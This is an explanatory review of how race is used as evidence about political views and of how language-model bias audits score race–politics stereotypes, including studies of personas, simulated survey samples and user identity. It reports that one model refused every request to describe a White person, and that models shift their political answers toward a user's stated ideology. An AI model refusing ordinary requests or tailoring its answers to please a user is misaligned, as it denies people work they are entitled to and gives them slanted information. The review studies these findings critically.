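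| What is known | Chance that a Black candidate is a Democrat | Chance that a White candidate is a Democrat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race only | 80% | 44% | 36 points |
| Race and one conservative position | 18% | 4% | 14 points |
| Race and two conservative positions | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1 point |
| Race and Republican Party membership | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

One conservative position outweighs race. A Black candidate who takes it is much less likely to be a Democrat than a White candidate about whom nothing else is known. Race hardly matters once two positions are known, and if the candidate's party is stated, there is nothing left to infer. Real positions tend to go together, so a second one would add less information than it does here.

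Until the party is known, the odds for the Black candidate stay about five times as high as those for the White candidate. Race remains evidence about party, but its effect on the answer soon becomes negligible. A small remaining gap in an experiment therefore does not prove that people reasoned badly.

Ideology is harder to infer because a candidate's party only partly indicates it. If Black Democrats are on average more liberal than White Democrats who have stated the same few positions, it is reasonable to guess that a Black Democratic candidate is slightly more liberal. The more issues the candidate has addressed, the less reason there is to guess from race.

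### Using a base rate or failing to drop it

The evidence could mean that people use race as a base rate when they know little else about a person and set it aside as they learn more, or that they keep using it even after they have better information.

Karl and Ryan's result favours the first reading, as do the tiny ideology gap in Wu and Huber's second experiment and the lack of any clear gap for Black and Latino Republicans. The best evidence for the second is Jones's finding that the stereotype persisted even when participants had specific information that contradicted it, in the form of a conservative record. Wu and Huber's first experiment also found a gap even though people knew the candidate's party and some of the candidate's positions. Fulton and Gershon's results could support either reading. White Democrats may have seen no racial difference because they knew more about their own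 party's candidates, or because, as Fulton and Gershon argue, people exaggerate their differences with someone who belongs to both another race and another party.

On ideology, the first reading fits most of the experiments better, though the second also applies to a small degree. In Wu and Huber's first experiment, a candidate's race affected how liberal they seemed about as much as some stated positions did, and more than any stand on affirmative action. In the second experiment, most differences in position mattered more than race. The gap between Black and White candidates was small in both experiments. It probably makes little difference to most judgements, though it could matter in a close election.

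Research outside politics also finds that people can drop a stereotype. *Implicit Stereotype Intensification and Reversal* (2019) describes experiments on implicit stereotypes, which researchers measure with timed sorting tasks. Participants learned that a Black person and a White person were equally competent or equally incompetent. In several studies, information about the individual eliminated the implicit stereotype.

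Although relevant information about someone would weaken a political stereotype, a detail that has no bearing on their politics can strengthen it. Berinsky and Mendelberg varied whether a candidate was Jewish, how liberal the candidate was and whether the candidate seemed dishonest. A hint of dishonesty made people see a Jewish candidate as more liberal, apparently because it brought to mind an old stereotype of Jews as shady, which activated the more acceptable stereotype of Jews as liberal. Participants rejected the stereotype of Jews as shady, but the candidate still lost support.

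Bayes' rule also leaves open whether anyone should use race before they know anything else about a person. Cao and Banaji (2016), in *The base rate principle and the fairness principle*, contrast judging two people by what is typical of their groups with judging them alike until facts distinguish them. The first approach makes fewer mistakes on average if the base rates are right, but it treats a Black conservative as a probable liberal until they prove otherwise. Once a person states their party, both approaches give the same answer about it.

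## How an audit turns an expectation into a score

To score a language model for bias, an auditor compares the model's output with a result that would count as unbiased. Auditors commonly define that result in one of three ways: the same output for every group, output that matches population figures, or no preference for any stereotype on a list. The same answers can pass under one definition and fail under another.

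### The scoring rules

An auditor who wants equal output compares the groups with one another and needs no outside data. The simplest score is the gap in percentage points. When there are several possible answers, auditors can use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of shares, P and Q, with their average, M:

JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ × [H(P) + H(Q)], where H(P) = −Σ p × log₂ p

H is the entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are spread. The divergence is 0 when two groups get identical output and 1 when they have no answer in common.

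An auditor who wants output to match the population needs a survey figure for each group. Cohen's h measures the distance between the share in the output, p₁, and the share in the population, p₂:

h = 2·arcsin√p₁ − 2·arcsin√p₂

A positive h means the model gives the answer too often. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The formula gives more weight to differences near 0 or 100 percent, so 3 percent against 0 gives an h of 0.35, while 53 percent against 50 gives only 0.06. Because h does not depend on the number of answers, auditors also test whether chance could explain the difference.

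An auditor with a list of stereotypes writes pairs of sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it, and counts how often the model prefers the first:

score = 100 × stereotyped choices ÷ all pairs

The usual target is 50. Some lists instead offer "unknown" as an answer and treat it as the correct one.

Equal output is by far the most common standard. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for comparing models, and found that 32 are based on the idea that a model should treat all groups alike. More than half of the 37 did not specify whether the output should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be.

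### Three verdicts on the same profiles

Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, scored four models against both equality and population figures. They asked each model for a 200-word description of a person, such as "a Hispanic man", followed by a list of attributes. For political affiliation, the model had to choose liberal, neutral or conservative. They collected 25 profiles of men and 25 of women for each racial group. These are the results for two of the models, in percent.

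| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ (Cohere): conservative | 60 | 0 | 16 | 2 |
| Command R+: liberal | 38 | 98 | 80 | 90 |
| Command R+: neutral | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI): conservative | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini: liberal | 96 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini: neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four models date from 2024 and are several generations old, so the results are more useful for showing how the scoring works than for judging current models.

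GPT-4o-mini passes the equality test, because it made nearly everyone liberal. Command R+ clearly fails it. Against population figures, GPT-4o-mini does badly for the same reason that it passed on equality. The reference figure for conservatives among White Americans was 33 percent, and the model produced 4 percent, an h of −0.82. Command R+ produced 60 percent, so its error went the other way:

h = 2·arcsin√0.60 − 2·arcsin√0.33 = 1.77 − 1.22 = 0.55

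The study did not use a stereotype list, but its results show how one would work. Suppose the list has four entries, which link White people with being conservative and Black, Hispanic and Asian people with being liberal. Among profiles that are not neutral, 85 percent of Command R+'s fit the list, compared with 75 percent of GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o-mini looks biased only because three of the four entries link a group with being liberal. With just the White and Black entries, its score falls to 52, close to the target of 50, while Command R+'s is still 81.

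| Reference point | Unbiased result | Command R+ | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal output: divergence between White and Black profiles | 0 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Population figures: significant differences in 12 comparisons | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| List of four stereotypes: profiles that fit | 50% | 85% | 75% |
| List of two stereotypes: profiles that fit | 50% | 81% | 52% |

Refusals can also distort a score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every request to describe a White person and half the requests to describe a Black person. When it did describe someone of a stated race, it almost always chose "liberal". Wang, Brignac and colleagues gave it the worst equality score of the four models for politics, 0.598, averaged over race, gender and age. The published answers match that score only if a refusal counts as completely different from "liberal".

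The researchers also ran the test with first names in place of stated groups. Command R+ then made only 14 percent of White profiles conservative, down from 60 percent. The names may have signalled more than race. The researchers took them from New York City birth records, choosing those most specific to one ethnic group. All four models made between 72 and 82 percent of the people with "White" names Jewish. Jewish voters are much more Democratic than White voters in general, so the national figure for White Americans was the wrong comparison.

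### A party figure in place of an ideology figure

The population test has a more basic problem. Command R+ made none of its 50 Black people conservative, and Wang, Brignac and colleagues found no significant difference from the population. They printed an h of −0.35 for this comparison. Working backwards gives the figure they must have used:

0 − 2·arcsin√p₂ = −0.35, so p₂ = sin²(0.175) ≈ 0.03

A reference figure of 3 percent is far too low for the share of Black Americans who call themselves conservative. In Pew's 2019 data, the share was 25 percent even among Black Democratic voters.

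The number comes from a source in the study's reference list, a chapter on party affiliation from Pew Research Center's *Wide Gender Gap, Growing Educational Divide in Voters’ Party Identification* (2018), which reports interviews with registered voters in 2017. Of the Black voters interviewed, 3 percent called themselves Republicans. The study's other figures for conservatives also match the Republican shares, which were 33 percent for White voters, 14 percent for Hispanic voters and 12 percent for Asian voters. Its "neutral" figures match the shares who called themselves independents, most of whom lean towards a party. So the audit scored models' answers about ideology against data on party identification.

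Pew Research Center's report does not break ideology down by race, but it allows a rough estimate. Counting people who lean towards a party, 15 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans called themselves conservative. Among Black voters, 84 percent were Democrats and 8 percent Republicans. If Black supporters of each party described themselves as the party's supporters did overall, the share of Black voters who were conservative would be

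0.84 × 0.15 + 0.08 × 0.68 ≈ 0.18

The next table applies the same estimate to every group and compares it with Command R+'s profiles.

| | Conservative profiles | Party reference | h | Estimated ideology reference | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 33% | 0.55 | 41% | 0.38 |
| Black | 0% | 3% | −0.35 | 18% | −0.88 |
| Hispanic | 16% | 14% | 0.06 | 28% | −0.29 |
| Asian | 2% | 12% | −0.42 | 28% | −0.83 |

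The verdict for Black people depends on the reference share. If 3 percent of Black people were conservative, a random sample of 50 would contain no conservatives about 22 percent of the time. If 18 percent were, that would happen about once in 20,000 samples. Any reference share above roughly 7 percent would have made the result statistically significant.

Measured against the party figures, Command R+ seemed about right for Black and Hispanic people and wrong mainly about White people. Measured against the ideology estimates, it made White people too conservative and every other group not conservative enough, which is the pattern that exaggerating a real difference would produce.

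The estimates are crude. Judging by the 2019 figure for Black Democrats, 18 percent is too low for Black voters, which would make the model's error larger. Many Black respondents may not use "conservative" in its political sense, as Hakeem Jefferson argues, so a survey of ideology is also an imperfect standard.

The mistake also affects GPT-4o-mini's overall result. When the prompts stated the group, the model's deviation score for politics was 0.889, meaning that 32 of 36 comparisons differed significantly from the reference. Three of the other four concerned Generation Alpha, for which the researchers had no political data. The model passed only the comparison on the share of Black people who are conservative, and it passed because the reference was 3 percent.

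A second problem is that the effect sizes imply that 39 percent of Black Americans are liberal, but in the Pew chapter 67 percent of Black voters were Democrats. The effect sizes also imply 39 percent for Hispanic Americans, while Pew's figure is 43 percent. Pew's figure for women is 39 percent, so the researchers may have copied it by mistake. The three reference shares for Black Americans add up to only 69 percent, which was easy to miss because the researchers tested each answer separately. Using 67 percent would reduce the h for Command R+'s Black liberals from 1.51 to 0.94, which is still a large difference.

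The study's main finding, that the models made too many people liberal, holds despite these errors. GPT-4o-mini made 96 percent of White people liberal, which is far too high by any of these figures. But the errors affect conclusions about which groups a model describes accurately.

### How stereotype lists choose their items

The best-known stereotype lists are from 2020 and 2021. StereoSet, released in 2020, asked online workers to supply words and sentences that fit a stereotype of a group, go against it, or are unrelated to it. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) counts 321 target terms in StereoSet, of which 149 concern race, 120 professions, 40 gender and 12 religion. For *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), workers wrote a sentence about a disadvantaged group and then changed the group to an advantaged one. The dataset has 1,508 sentence pairs covering nine kinds of bias.

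StereoSet compares different descriptions of the same group, such as "girls are smart" and "girls are stupid", while CrowS-Pairs applies the same description to different groups. A CrowS-Pairs item about politics might therefore compare "Black people vote for Democrats" with "White people vote for Democrats", and a StereoSet item would compare "Black people vote for Democrats" with "Black people vote for Republicans". Only the CrowS-Pairs item measures whether the model links the party more closely to one group than to the other.

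Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote the questions in *BBQ* (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering) themselves, using 325 templates to produce 58,492 questions. For each template, they required a source showing that the stereotype was negative or had caused harm. The source could be a research article, a news story, a Wikipedia page or a personal blog. One question mentions an Asian man and a Black man at a courthouse and asks who uses drugs. With no more information, the correct answer is "unknown". A longer version identifies the drug user, to test whether the stereotype overrides the facts.

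None of these lists has a category that pairs race with politics, although an item filed under race could mention politics. Such an item is unlikely in BBQ because of how it was built. Its nine categories mostly follow the groups that US employment discrimination law protects, and its questions target traits that American society regards as bad, which don't include voting Democratic. BBQ comes closest in its religion category, which includes a stereotype that accuses Jews of dual loyalty. KoBBQ, the Korean version, has a category for political orientation, but it covers stereotypes about progressives and conservatives.

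Suppose BBQ included a question that mentions a Black man and a White man leaving a polling station and asks who voted for the Democrat. "The Black man" is the better guess, but BBQ would count it as biased. Parrish and colleagues accept that some of the stereotypes in BBQ reflect real differences, such as poorer hearing among older adults, but argue that this does not justify attributing the trait to a particular person. Whether guessing someone's vote from their race does similar harm is debatable.

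### What Blodgett and colleagues criticised

Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, checked samples of about 100 items from each of several lists. The title comes from a StereoSet item on race that follows a remark about liking Norwegian salmon with a sentence about an exchange student. The item mentions a fish instead of a group of people and treats a nationality as a race.

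Only 3 percent of the items in CrowS-Pairs were free of problems. In StereoSet, the figure was 6 percent for items that fill in a word and zero for items that add a sentence. Many problems were small, such as spelling mistakes or paired sentences that differed by more than one word. Yet *CrowS-Pairs* had reported that its own reviewers found 80 percent of a sample valid, against 62 percent for StereoSet. Ordinary readers can recognise a stereotype in a sentence even when the sentence is too flawed to measure bias.

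Several of the criticisms would apply to any list about race and politics. One is that some items test for bias with statements that are true. StereoSet, for instance, includes the statement that most people in Afghanistan are Muslim. "Most Black voters support Democrats" would have the same problem, because a model that assigned it no higher probability than its opposite would be inaccurate.

Blodgett and colleagues also object that neither list justifies 50 percent as the ideal score or balances its items so that 50 would mean "unbiased". Removing two entries from the list changes GPT-4o-mini's score from 75 to 52, which shows how much the choice of items can matter. A preference for one sentence also means little if the model would almost never write either. The scores give every item equal weight, however harmful or trivial, and come with no test of statistical significance.

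Blodgett and colleagues argue that nobody can tell what a high or low score means until a list's makers explain what they count as a stereotype and why. Their critique does not show that the lists measure nothing, and because they did not rerun any models on a corrected list, they could not say how far the scores would move.

### Newer lists

Some later researchers have repaired the old lists. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) revised items from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs along the lines Blodgett and colleagues proposed, focusing on gender. *StereoDetect* (2025) reworked part of StereoSet into a dataset for recognising stereotypes in text.

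Others have adapted BBQ to different countries. *BanglaBBQ* (2026), which combines new and adapted templates for Bangladesh, describes their methods. KoBBQ kept, changed or dropped each American template, added Korean ones and used a survey to check which groups people associate with each stereotype. It also found that a machine translation of BBQ measured bias differently from the adapted version. Even an existing list in Bengali was not enough for Bangladesh, because it had been written for India. An American list of racial-political stereotypes would need at least as much reworking, because both the groups and the parties differ from country to country.

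The original BBQ remains in use. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) used it with StereoSet, and *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) used its questions on gender, nationality and religion to test a method for reducing bias. A model can therefore score well for low bias in 2026 even if no one has tested what it assumes about race and politics.

### What the scores can hide

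An audit can confirm its own assumption. When a model ignored the three options and answered "Republican", Wang, Brignac and colleagues recorded "conservative". They then compared the result with the share of people who are Republicans. A model that treated every Republican as a conservative would lose no points for it, because the scoring did the same. Stereotype lists carry a similar risk. If a list includes "Black people are liberal" because the belief is widespread, a model's preference for that sentence shows that the model has picked up a common association, but not that the association is false or harmful.

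Scores can also miss errors that reverse a stereotype. GPT-4o-mini made 96 percent of White people liberal, which is a serious error about White Americans. But it also made 100 percent of Black people liberal, and the two results offset each other when averaged across the two listed stereotypes, which leaves a nearly perfect score.

BBQ's bias score has the same weakness. For questions without enough information, it is

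score = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × stereotyped answers ÷ answers other than "unknown" − 1]

Suppose a model answers 100 such questions, giving 60 "unknown" answers, 30 stereotyped answers and 10 that reverse the stereotype. The score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20 on the scale from −100 to 100 that *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) uses. If the 40 unsupported answers split evenly, the score is zero, although the model is still guessing from group membership 40 percent of the time. Reporting accuracy next to the bias score, as BBQ does, reveals this guessing.

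Population figures go out of date, so a model whose output stays the same could match the population in one year and no longer match it a few years later. Wang, Brignac and colleagues tested models from 2024 against surveys from 2017. In 2017, 27 percent of Asian American registered voters were Republicans or leaned Republican, compared with 34 percent in Pew's survey of 2022 and 2023. The 2017 interviews were only in English, which may explain part of the change. The Republican share of the Hispanic vote has changed much more since 2016, first rising and then falling.

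An audit based on accurate figures can still reward the wrong behaviour. A developer who trained a model to match the 2017 party figures would teach it to make 67 percent of Black characters Democrats and 3 percent Republicans. That might suit someone who wants a realistic crowd for a simulation, but not a user who asks for help with a letter and gets one that assumes their party from their race. Wang, Brignac and colleagues present their population comparison as a description and warn that matching the real world may not be desirable.

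Equal output has the opposite fault. A model that gave the same answer for every group would be wrong about how Black and White Americans vote. Wang, Phan and colleagues tried to avoid both faults by asking some questions where the groups really differ and others where they should be treated alike. Each of their eight tests has 1,000 questions of each kind. On the questions where groups differ, the score is

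difference awareness = correct answers ÷ all questions where the groups differ

A companion score falls when the model distinguishes between groups when it should not. None of the eight tests concerns party or ideology, but the same design would work for them. One question might be whether Black or White voters gave Harris a larger share of their votes in 2024, which has a factual answer. Another might be whether a Black or a White resident should get help registering to vote, where race should make no difference.

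### Why auditors need a stated expectation

If auditors responded to these problems by dropping their expectations about race and politics and reporting any differences they found, some of those differences would be due to chance, because models vary from one answer to the next. With 50 profiles per group, the margin of error for a share near one half is about 14 percentage points.

The test with names shows why it helps to state an expectation first. Command R+ made 14 percent of the people with White names conservative, 12 percent of those with Asian names, 8 percent of those with Hispanic names, none of those with Black names, and 12 percent of those in a fifth set that the researchers labelled "Neutral". Wang, Brignac and colleagues took the zero as a sign of "a slight ethnic bias". If the model treated White and Black names alike, a gap of 14 points or more between them would still occur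 about once in 80 tries. An auditor who had predicted that gap would have fairly good evidence of a difference. But five sets make ten possible pairs, and an auditor who picked the largest gap among them would have to allow for the other nine. After the usual correction, the result is no longer significant.

An expectation also determines whether a real difference matters. Command R+'s 60-point gap between White and Black people is too large to be chance. To call it harmful, an auditor needs a view about what the model should have done, such as matching the groups' actual politics or ignoring race.

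An audit can document that view precisely. For 1,540 questions, most of its total, *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) uses the recorded answers of Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning respondents to the same survey items. A reader can see which people and which measure each comparison relies on.

A documented reference figure can still be wrong. Wang, Brignac and colleagues compared ideology with party, but because they named the Pew chapter they used and printed an effect size for every comparison, others can find the mistake and recalculate the result.

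## What language models do when told or shown a person's race

Researchers can give a language model a person's race in three kinds of task. They might tell the model to fill in a questionnaire as if it were a Black woman, ask it what Black women think, or ask it a policy question after mentioning that the person asking is a Black woman. Role-played answers should resemble those of real members of the group, descriptions should be accurate, and the answer to a policy question should arguably not depend on who asks it. A model can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another.

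### Answering as a member of a group

In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025) gave eight models the Political Compass, a popular online test that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. They ran the test once with no persona, as a baseline. They then told each model to suppose it was "a person of white ethnicity", or of Black, Asian or Latino ethnicity, and to agree or disagree with each proposition.

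The makers of the Political Compass don't publish their scoring, so the researchers worked out which way each proposition leans, using human annotators and three of the models. Their formula for the score simplifies to

score = share of right-wing propositions the model accepts − share of left-wing propositions it accepts

The economic axis runs from −1 (entirely left-wing) to +1 (entirely right-wing). The table gives each model's baseline on this axis and how far each persona moved the model from it.

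| | Baseline | White | Black | Latino | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-flash | −0.81 | +0.61 | −0.03 | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash-lite | −0.70 | +0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.62 | −0.02 | −0.22 | −0.38 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.83 | −0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Llama-3.3 | −0.92 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Llama-4 | −0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.92 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0 |
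| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | −0.57 | 0 | +0.08 | 0 | 0 |

The White persona in Gemini-2.0-flash produced by far the largest shift. The shift fits the stereotype of White people as conservative, but the resulting score of about −0.20 was still left of centre.

Löhr and colleagues' printed formula for the shift has the wrong sign. It subtracts the persona's score from the baseline, which would put Gemini's White persona at −1.42, beyond the end of the scale. The published shifts must be the persona's score minus the baseline, which is also how the researchers describe them.

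Comparing two ethnic personas measures the effect of race better than comparing one persona with the baseline, because any persona may change a model's answers. Telling Gemini-2.5-flash that it was "a man", with no mention of race, moved it 0.30 to the left, further than the Black persona did. The White persona scored more than 0.1 to the right of the Black one in only two of the eight models, Gemini-2.0-flash (by 0.63) and Gemini-2.5-flash (by 0.20).

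Löhr and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the Llama models resistant to stereotyping. Part of the explanation could be that the models had little room to move left. Llama-3.3 started at −0.92, so its Black and Latino personas reached the end of the scale at −1 by moving only 0.08. Seven of the 32 combinations of model and ethnic persona ended at −1. The lack of room on the left can't explain why the White persona didn't move either Llama model to the right, where there was plenty of room.

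Many of the published shifts are exactly 0.083, which is what one changed answer out of twelve would produce. A difference that small could easily disappear on a rerun, and the tables give no margins of error. The shift of 0.61 for Gemini-2.0-flash's White persona is less likely to disappear, since it requires at least six changed answers.

The Political Compass is also a weak measure. Löhr and colleagues acknowledge that it is not scientifically validated, and they cite critics who found that small changes in a prompt can alter a model's result. Forcing the model to agree or disagree may produce opinions it would not express in ordinary conversation. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing personas within the test than for placing a model on a real political spectrum.

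### Simulated survey samples

Some researchers use personas to stand in for survey respondents. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) popularised the idea in *Out of One, Many*, using GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. They wrote short first-person descriptions based on the characteristics of thousands of real survey respondents and had the model answer in each person's place, calling the result a "silicon sample". They argued that GPT-3 had "algorithmic fidelity", meaning that it could reproduce the patterns of opinion in many groups if the prompt described the group well enough.

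In one test, GPT-3 and real people each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Argyle and colleagues then asked 2,873 people to read some of the lists and guess whether a person or GPT-3 had written each one. The readers attributed 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's lists to humans. GPT-3's lists were therefore convincing, but the test didn't measure whether a simulated group would hold as wide a range of opinions as the real one. The descriptions of people given to GPT-3 often included their party and ideology, so the model rarely had to guess anyone's politics from race.

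Later research found that models make the members of a group too similar, a problem often called flattening. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) attributes some of the lost variety to the fine-tuning that developers use to make a model helpful and safe. It also cites a more successful method, in which researchers simulated people using two-hour interviews with them. The simulations matched the participants' survey answers 85 percent as well as the participants matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later. However, researchers have less need to simulate people they have already interviewed.

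Models also tend to exaggerate differences between groups. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party of real respondents to the US General Social Survey. Politics explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67 percent of the variation in the models' answers. None of the models predicted individuals' answers better than a table of the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics.

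Chen and colleagues present this as the opposite of flattening, but the two errors can occur together. The share of variation that a group label explains is

share explained = variance between groups ÷ (variance between groups + variance within groups)

Suppose two equally large parties have average answers 1 point apart, with a standard deviation of 2 points within each party. Party then explains about 6 percent of the variance in answers. If a model doubles the gap between the averages and halves the standard deviation within each party, party explains 50 percent.

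Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found that simulated survey respondents differed too much between parties and too little within them. They gave three models the demographic details, party and ideology of real respondents. In the most extreme case, GPT-6.1-Sol, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 2.2 times as large as among real people, and the spread within each party was 41 percent as large. Party explained 7.6 times as much of the variation as it should have. Unlike the other two models, GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

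Raising the randomness of the output, or telling the model that real people hold mixed views, made the simulated people more varied but also less consistent. In one model, they contradicted their earlier answers far more often than real people do. Bang and colleagues got better results by giving each simulated person some lasting differences from their party, such as a more liberal view on one issue, and by making these differences more common among those who follow politics less. This improved the two open models more than it improved GPT-6.1-Sol.

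Race seems to influence simulated answers less than party does. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found that replacing a persona's entire demographic identity changed a model's answers by less than 2 percent of their average error, and that race was among the weakest attributes. A simulated sample can therefore exaggerate the difference between Democrats and Republicans while missing real differences between Black and White people.

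### A Black Republican

A persona that goes against the stereotype, such as a Black conservative or a Black Republican, tests whether a model can use both race and politics. Researchers are also most tempted to simulate groups like this, because a large national survey may include only about thirty Black Republicans.

*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) compared eight models' answers with those of real people in 15 rounds of a Pew survey. Among real people, a subgroup's opinions were close to the sum of the effects of its characteristics. Suppose 50 percent of all Americans support a policy, but 70 percent of Black Americans and 30 percent of Republicans do. Being Black adds 20 points and being a Republican subtracts 20, so about 50 percent of Black Republicans should support it. A model that ignored race would predict 30 percent.

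The researchers inferred which facts the models had used from the models' errors. A model told only that people are Black makes certain mistakes about their opinions, and a model told only that they are Republicans makes others. If a model given both facts used both, its mistakes about Black Republicans should look like the two sets added together. But the mistakes for one characteristic alone were the better match in 75 to 81 percent of comparisons, depending on the model (78 percent for GPT-4o-mini). The figure would have been about 84 percent if the models had used only one fact and, because of random noise, about 40 percent even if they had fully used both.

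The models dropped race and religion most consistently. They kept party in 54 to 62 percent of cases where it was the stronger influence among real people, and in 42 to 47 percent where it was not. A simulated Black Republican may therefore sometimes answer much like any other simulated Republican, although which characteristic the models kept varied widely between questions. Telling GPT-4o-mini to combine both identities made no difference. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the newest models in the study, did no better.

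Ignoring race makes sense when the only question is which party someone belongs to and the prompt already states it, but not when the question is about their opinions on other subjects. In the Pew data, race made more difference than party on crime and the economy, and party mattered most only in the surveys about politics. In GPT-4o-mini's answers, party was the strongest influence on 12 of the 15 topics.

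When the prompt gave only one characteristic, GPT-4o-mini exaggerated the effect of party but got the size of the effect of race about right on average. That average included large errors. For example, on worries about jobs, about 23 percent of Hispanic respondents would have had to change their answers for the group to match the general population, but the model gave exactly the same answers for Hispanic people as for everyone else.

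The Pew surveys are from 2017 to 2021, and political differences between racial groups have changed since then. This affects how accurate a model's figures are today, but matters less for whether the model combines two characteristics.

### Describing a group

In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked six models to describe Democrats and Republicans rather than role-play as members of either party. The study does not measure racial stereotypes in models, but its method is still relevant because it uses the kernel-of-truth idea to separate real differences between groups from exaggerations of them.

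The models placed each party on scales from the American National Election Studies. On health insurance, for example, 1 stood for a government plan and 7 for private insurance. Jeoung and colleagues compared the models' answers with where Democratic and Republican respondents placed themselves, and with where human respondents placed the parties. They measured exaggeration with this equation, here written for Republicans:

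predicted average = actual Republican average + γ × (actual Republican average − actual Democratic average)

If γ (gamma) is zero, the prediction is accurate. If γ is positive, the model has the direction right but places Republicans too far from Democrats. For example, if Republicans actually average 4.5 and Democrats 3.5, a γ of 0.44, the average for human respondents, gives a predicted Republican position of 4.94. A γ of 1.66, the highest average among the models, gives 6.16.

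| | γ |
|---|---|
| Human respondents | 0.44 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 0.76 |
| Llama2-70b | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 |
| Gemini | 1.66 |

On average, all six models exaggerated more than people did, but γ varied so much between the ten questions that the ranking of the models is unreliable. A second questionnaire, about moral values, had no human comparison, and the models' average γ on it ranged from −0.33 to 0.90.

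Some of what looks like exaggeration may be accurate, as in Bordalo and colleagues' data, because the question was about the parties, not their ordinary supporters. People also guessed about the parties, so the comparison between models and people is more reliable than any single value of γ.

A second measure, ε (epsilon), tests whether the exaggeration is greater where some answers are especially distinctive of one party. For Republicans it uses

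predicted average = actual average + ε × (R − 1)

R is the representativeness of the two most distinctively Republican answers. If 30 percent of Republicans and 10 percent of Democrats choose them, R is 3, and an ε of 0.5 raises the predicted Republican average by 1 point. For Democrats, the equation subtracts the last term instead of adding it.

On the political questions, ε was positive for Democrats in all six models, ranging from 0.92 to 4.00. For Republicans it was positive in only four, and two of those four values may be copying errors, because they and their standard deviations are almost identical to those for the same models' γ. The equation gives a larger prediction whenever R is larger, so a positive average ε doesn't by itself prove that distinctive answers caused the exaggeration.

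Jeoung and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt. One warned the model about overestimating distinctive traits, one asked for reasons, and one showed the model its first answer along with the warning and asked for a revision. They measured the results with κ (kappa):

κ = how distinctive an answer is in the model's predictions ÷ the actual share of the group that chooses it

For GPT-4, κ fell from 115 to 27 with the warning, 33 with reasons and 25 with revision. The same prompts had little effect on Qwen2.5-72b, and the warning raised κ for Llama3-8b from 11 to 17. A lower κ isn't always an improvement, because a model can reach a low score by understating real differences. The survey answers gave a κ of about 18, and Llama3-8b and Qwen2.5-72b were already below that with the original prompt.

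The γ equation can also be applied, roughly, to the racial profiles that Wang, Brignac and colleagues generated. In Command R+'s profiles, 60 percent of White people and none of the Black people were conservative, compared with estimated true shares of 41 and 18 percent. The equation gives a γ of about 0.8 for both groups, similar to most of the values for parties. That figure depends on rough estimates, and it doesn't apply to GPT-4o-mini, which made almost all the profiles liberal and so understated the difference between the groups.

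### Answering a user whose race is known

People sometimes mention their race when they ask a chatbot for help, and the model may also guess it. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) studied how models infer a user's identity from stereotypical details in a conversation and adjust their answers, but it did not cover political questions. A model that assumes a Black user is liberal might give that user more liberal answers.

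*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested this with POLI-SHIFT, a set of political questions that measures how a model's answers change with the wording or the user. In one part, an invented user gives their race, gender, age, education and ideology, then asks a question from a national election survey. For example, the user might be a liberal Black man in his 40s who finished secondary school and asks whether the United States should give military aid to Israel. The model answers on a five-point scale.

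The researchers combined ten racial categories, three genders, six ages, five levels of education and three ideologies to make 2,700 different users. The questions covered the United States, Britain and Australia. Eight models gave enough usable answers for the main analysis.

The user's stated ideology affected the answers far more than any other attribute. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured this with partial η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in answers that an attribute explains after accounting for the other attributes, the topic and the country. Partial η² ranged from .102 to .370 for ideology and from .002 to .010 for race. No attribute other than ideology exceeded .019.

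The next table shows how many points some of the attributes moved the answers on the five-point scale. Positive numbers are shifts in the liberal direction. The first two columns are relative to an ideologically neutral user, and the others are relative to a White user.

| | Liberal | Conservative | Black | Hispanic | East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | +0.59 | −0.24 | +0.09 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
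| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.52 | −0.63 | +0.13 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
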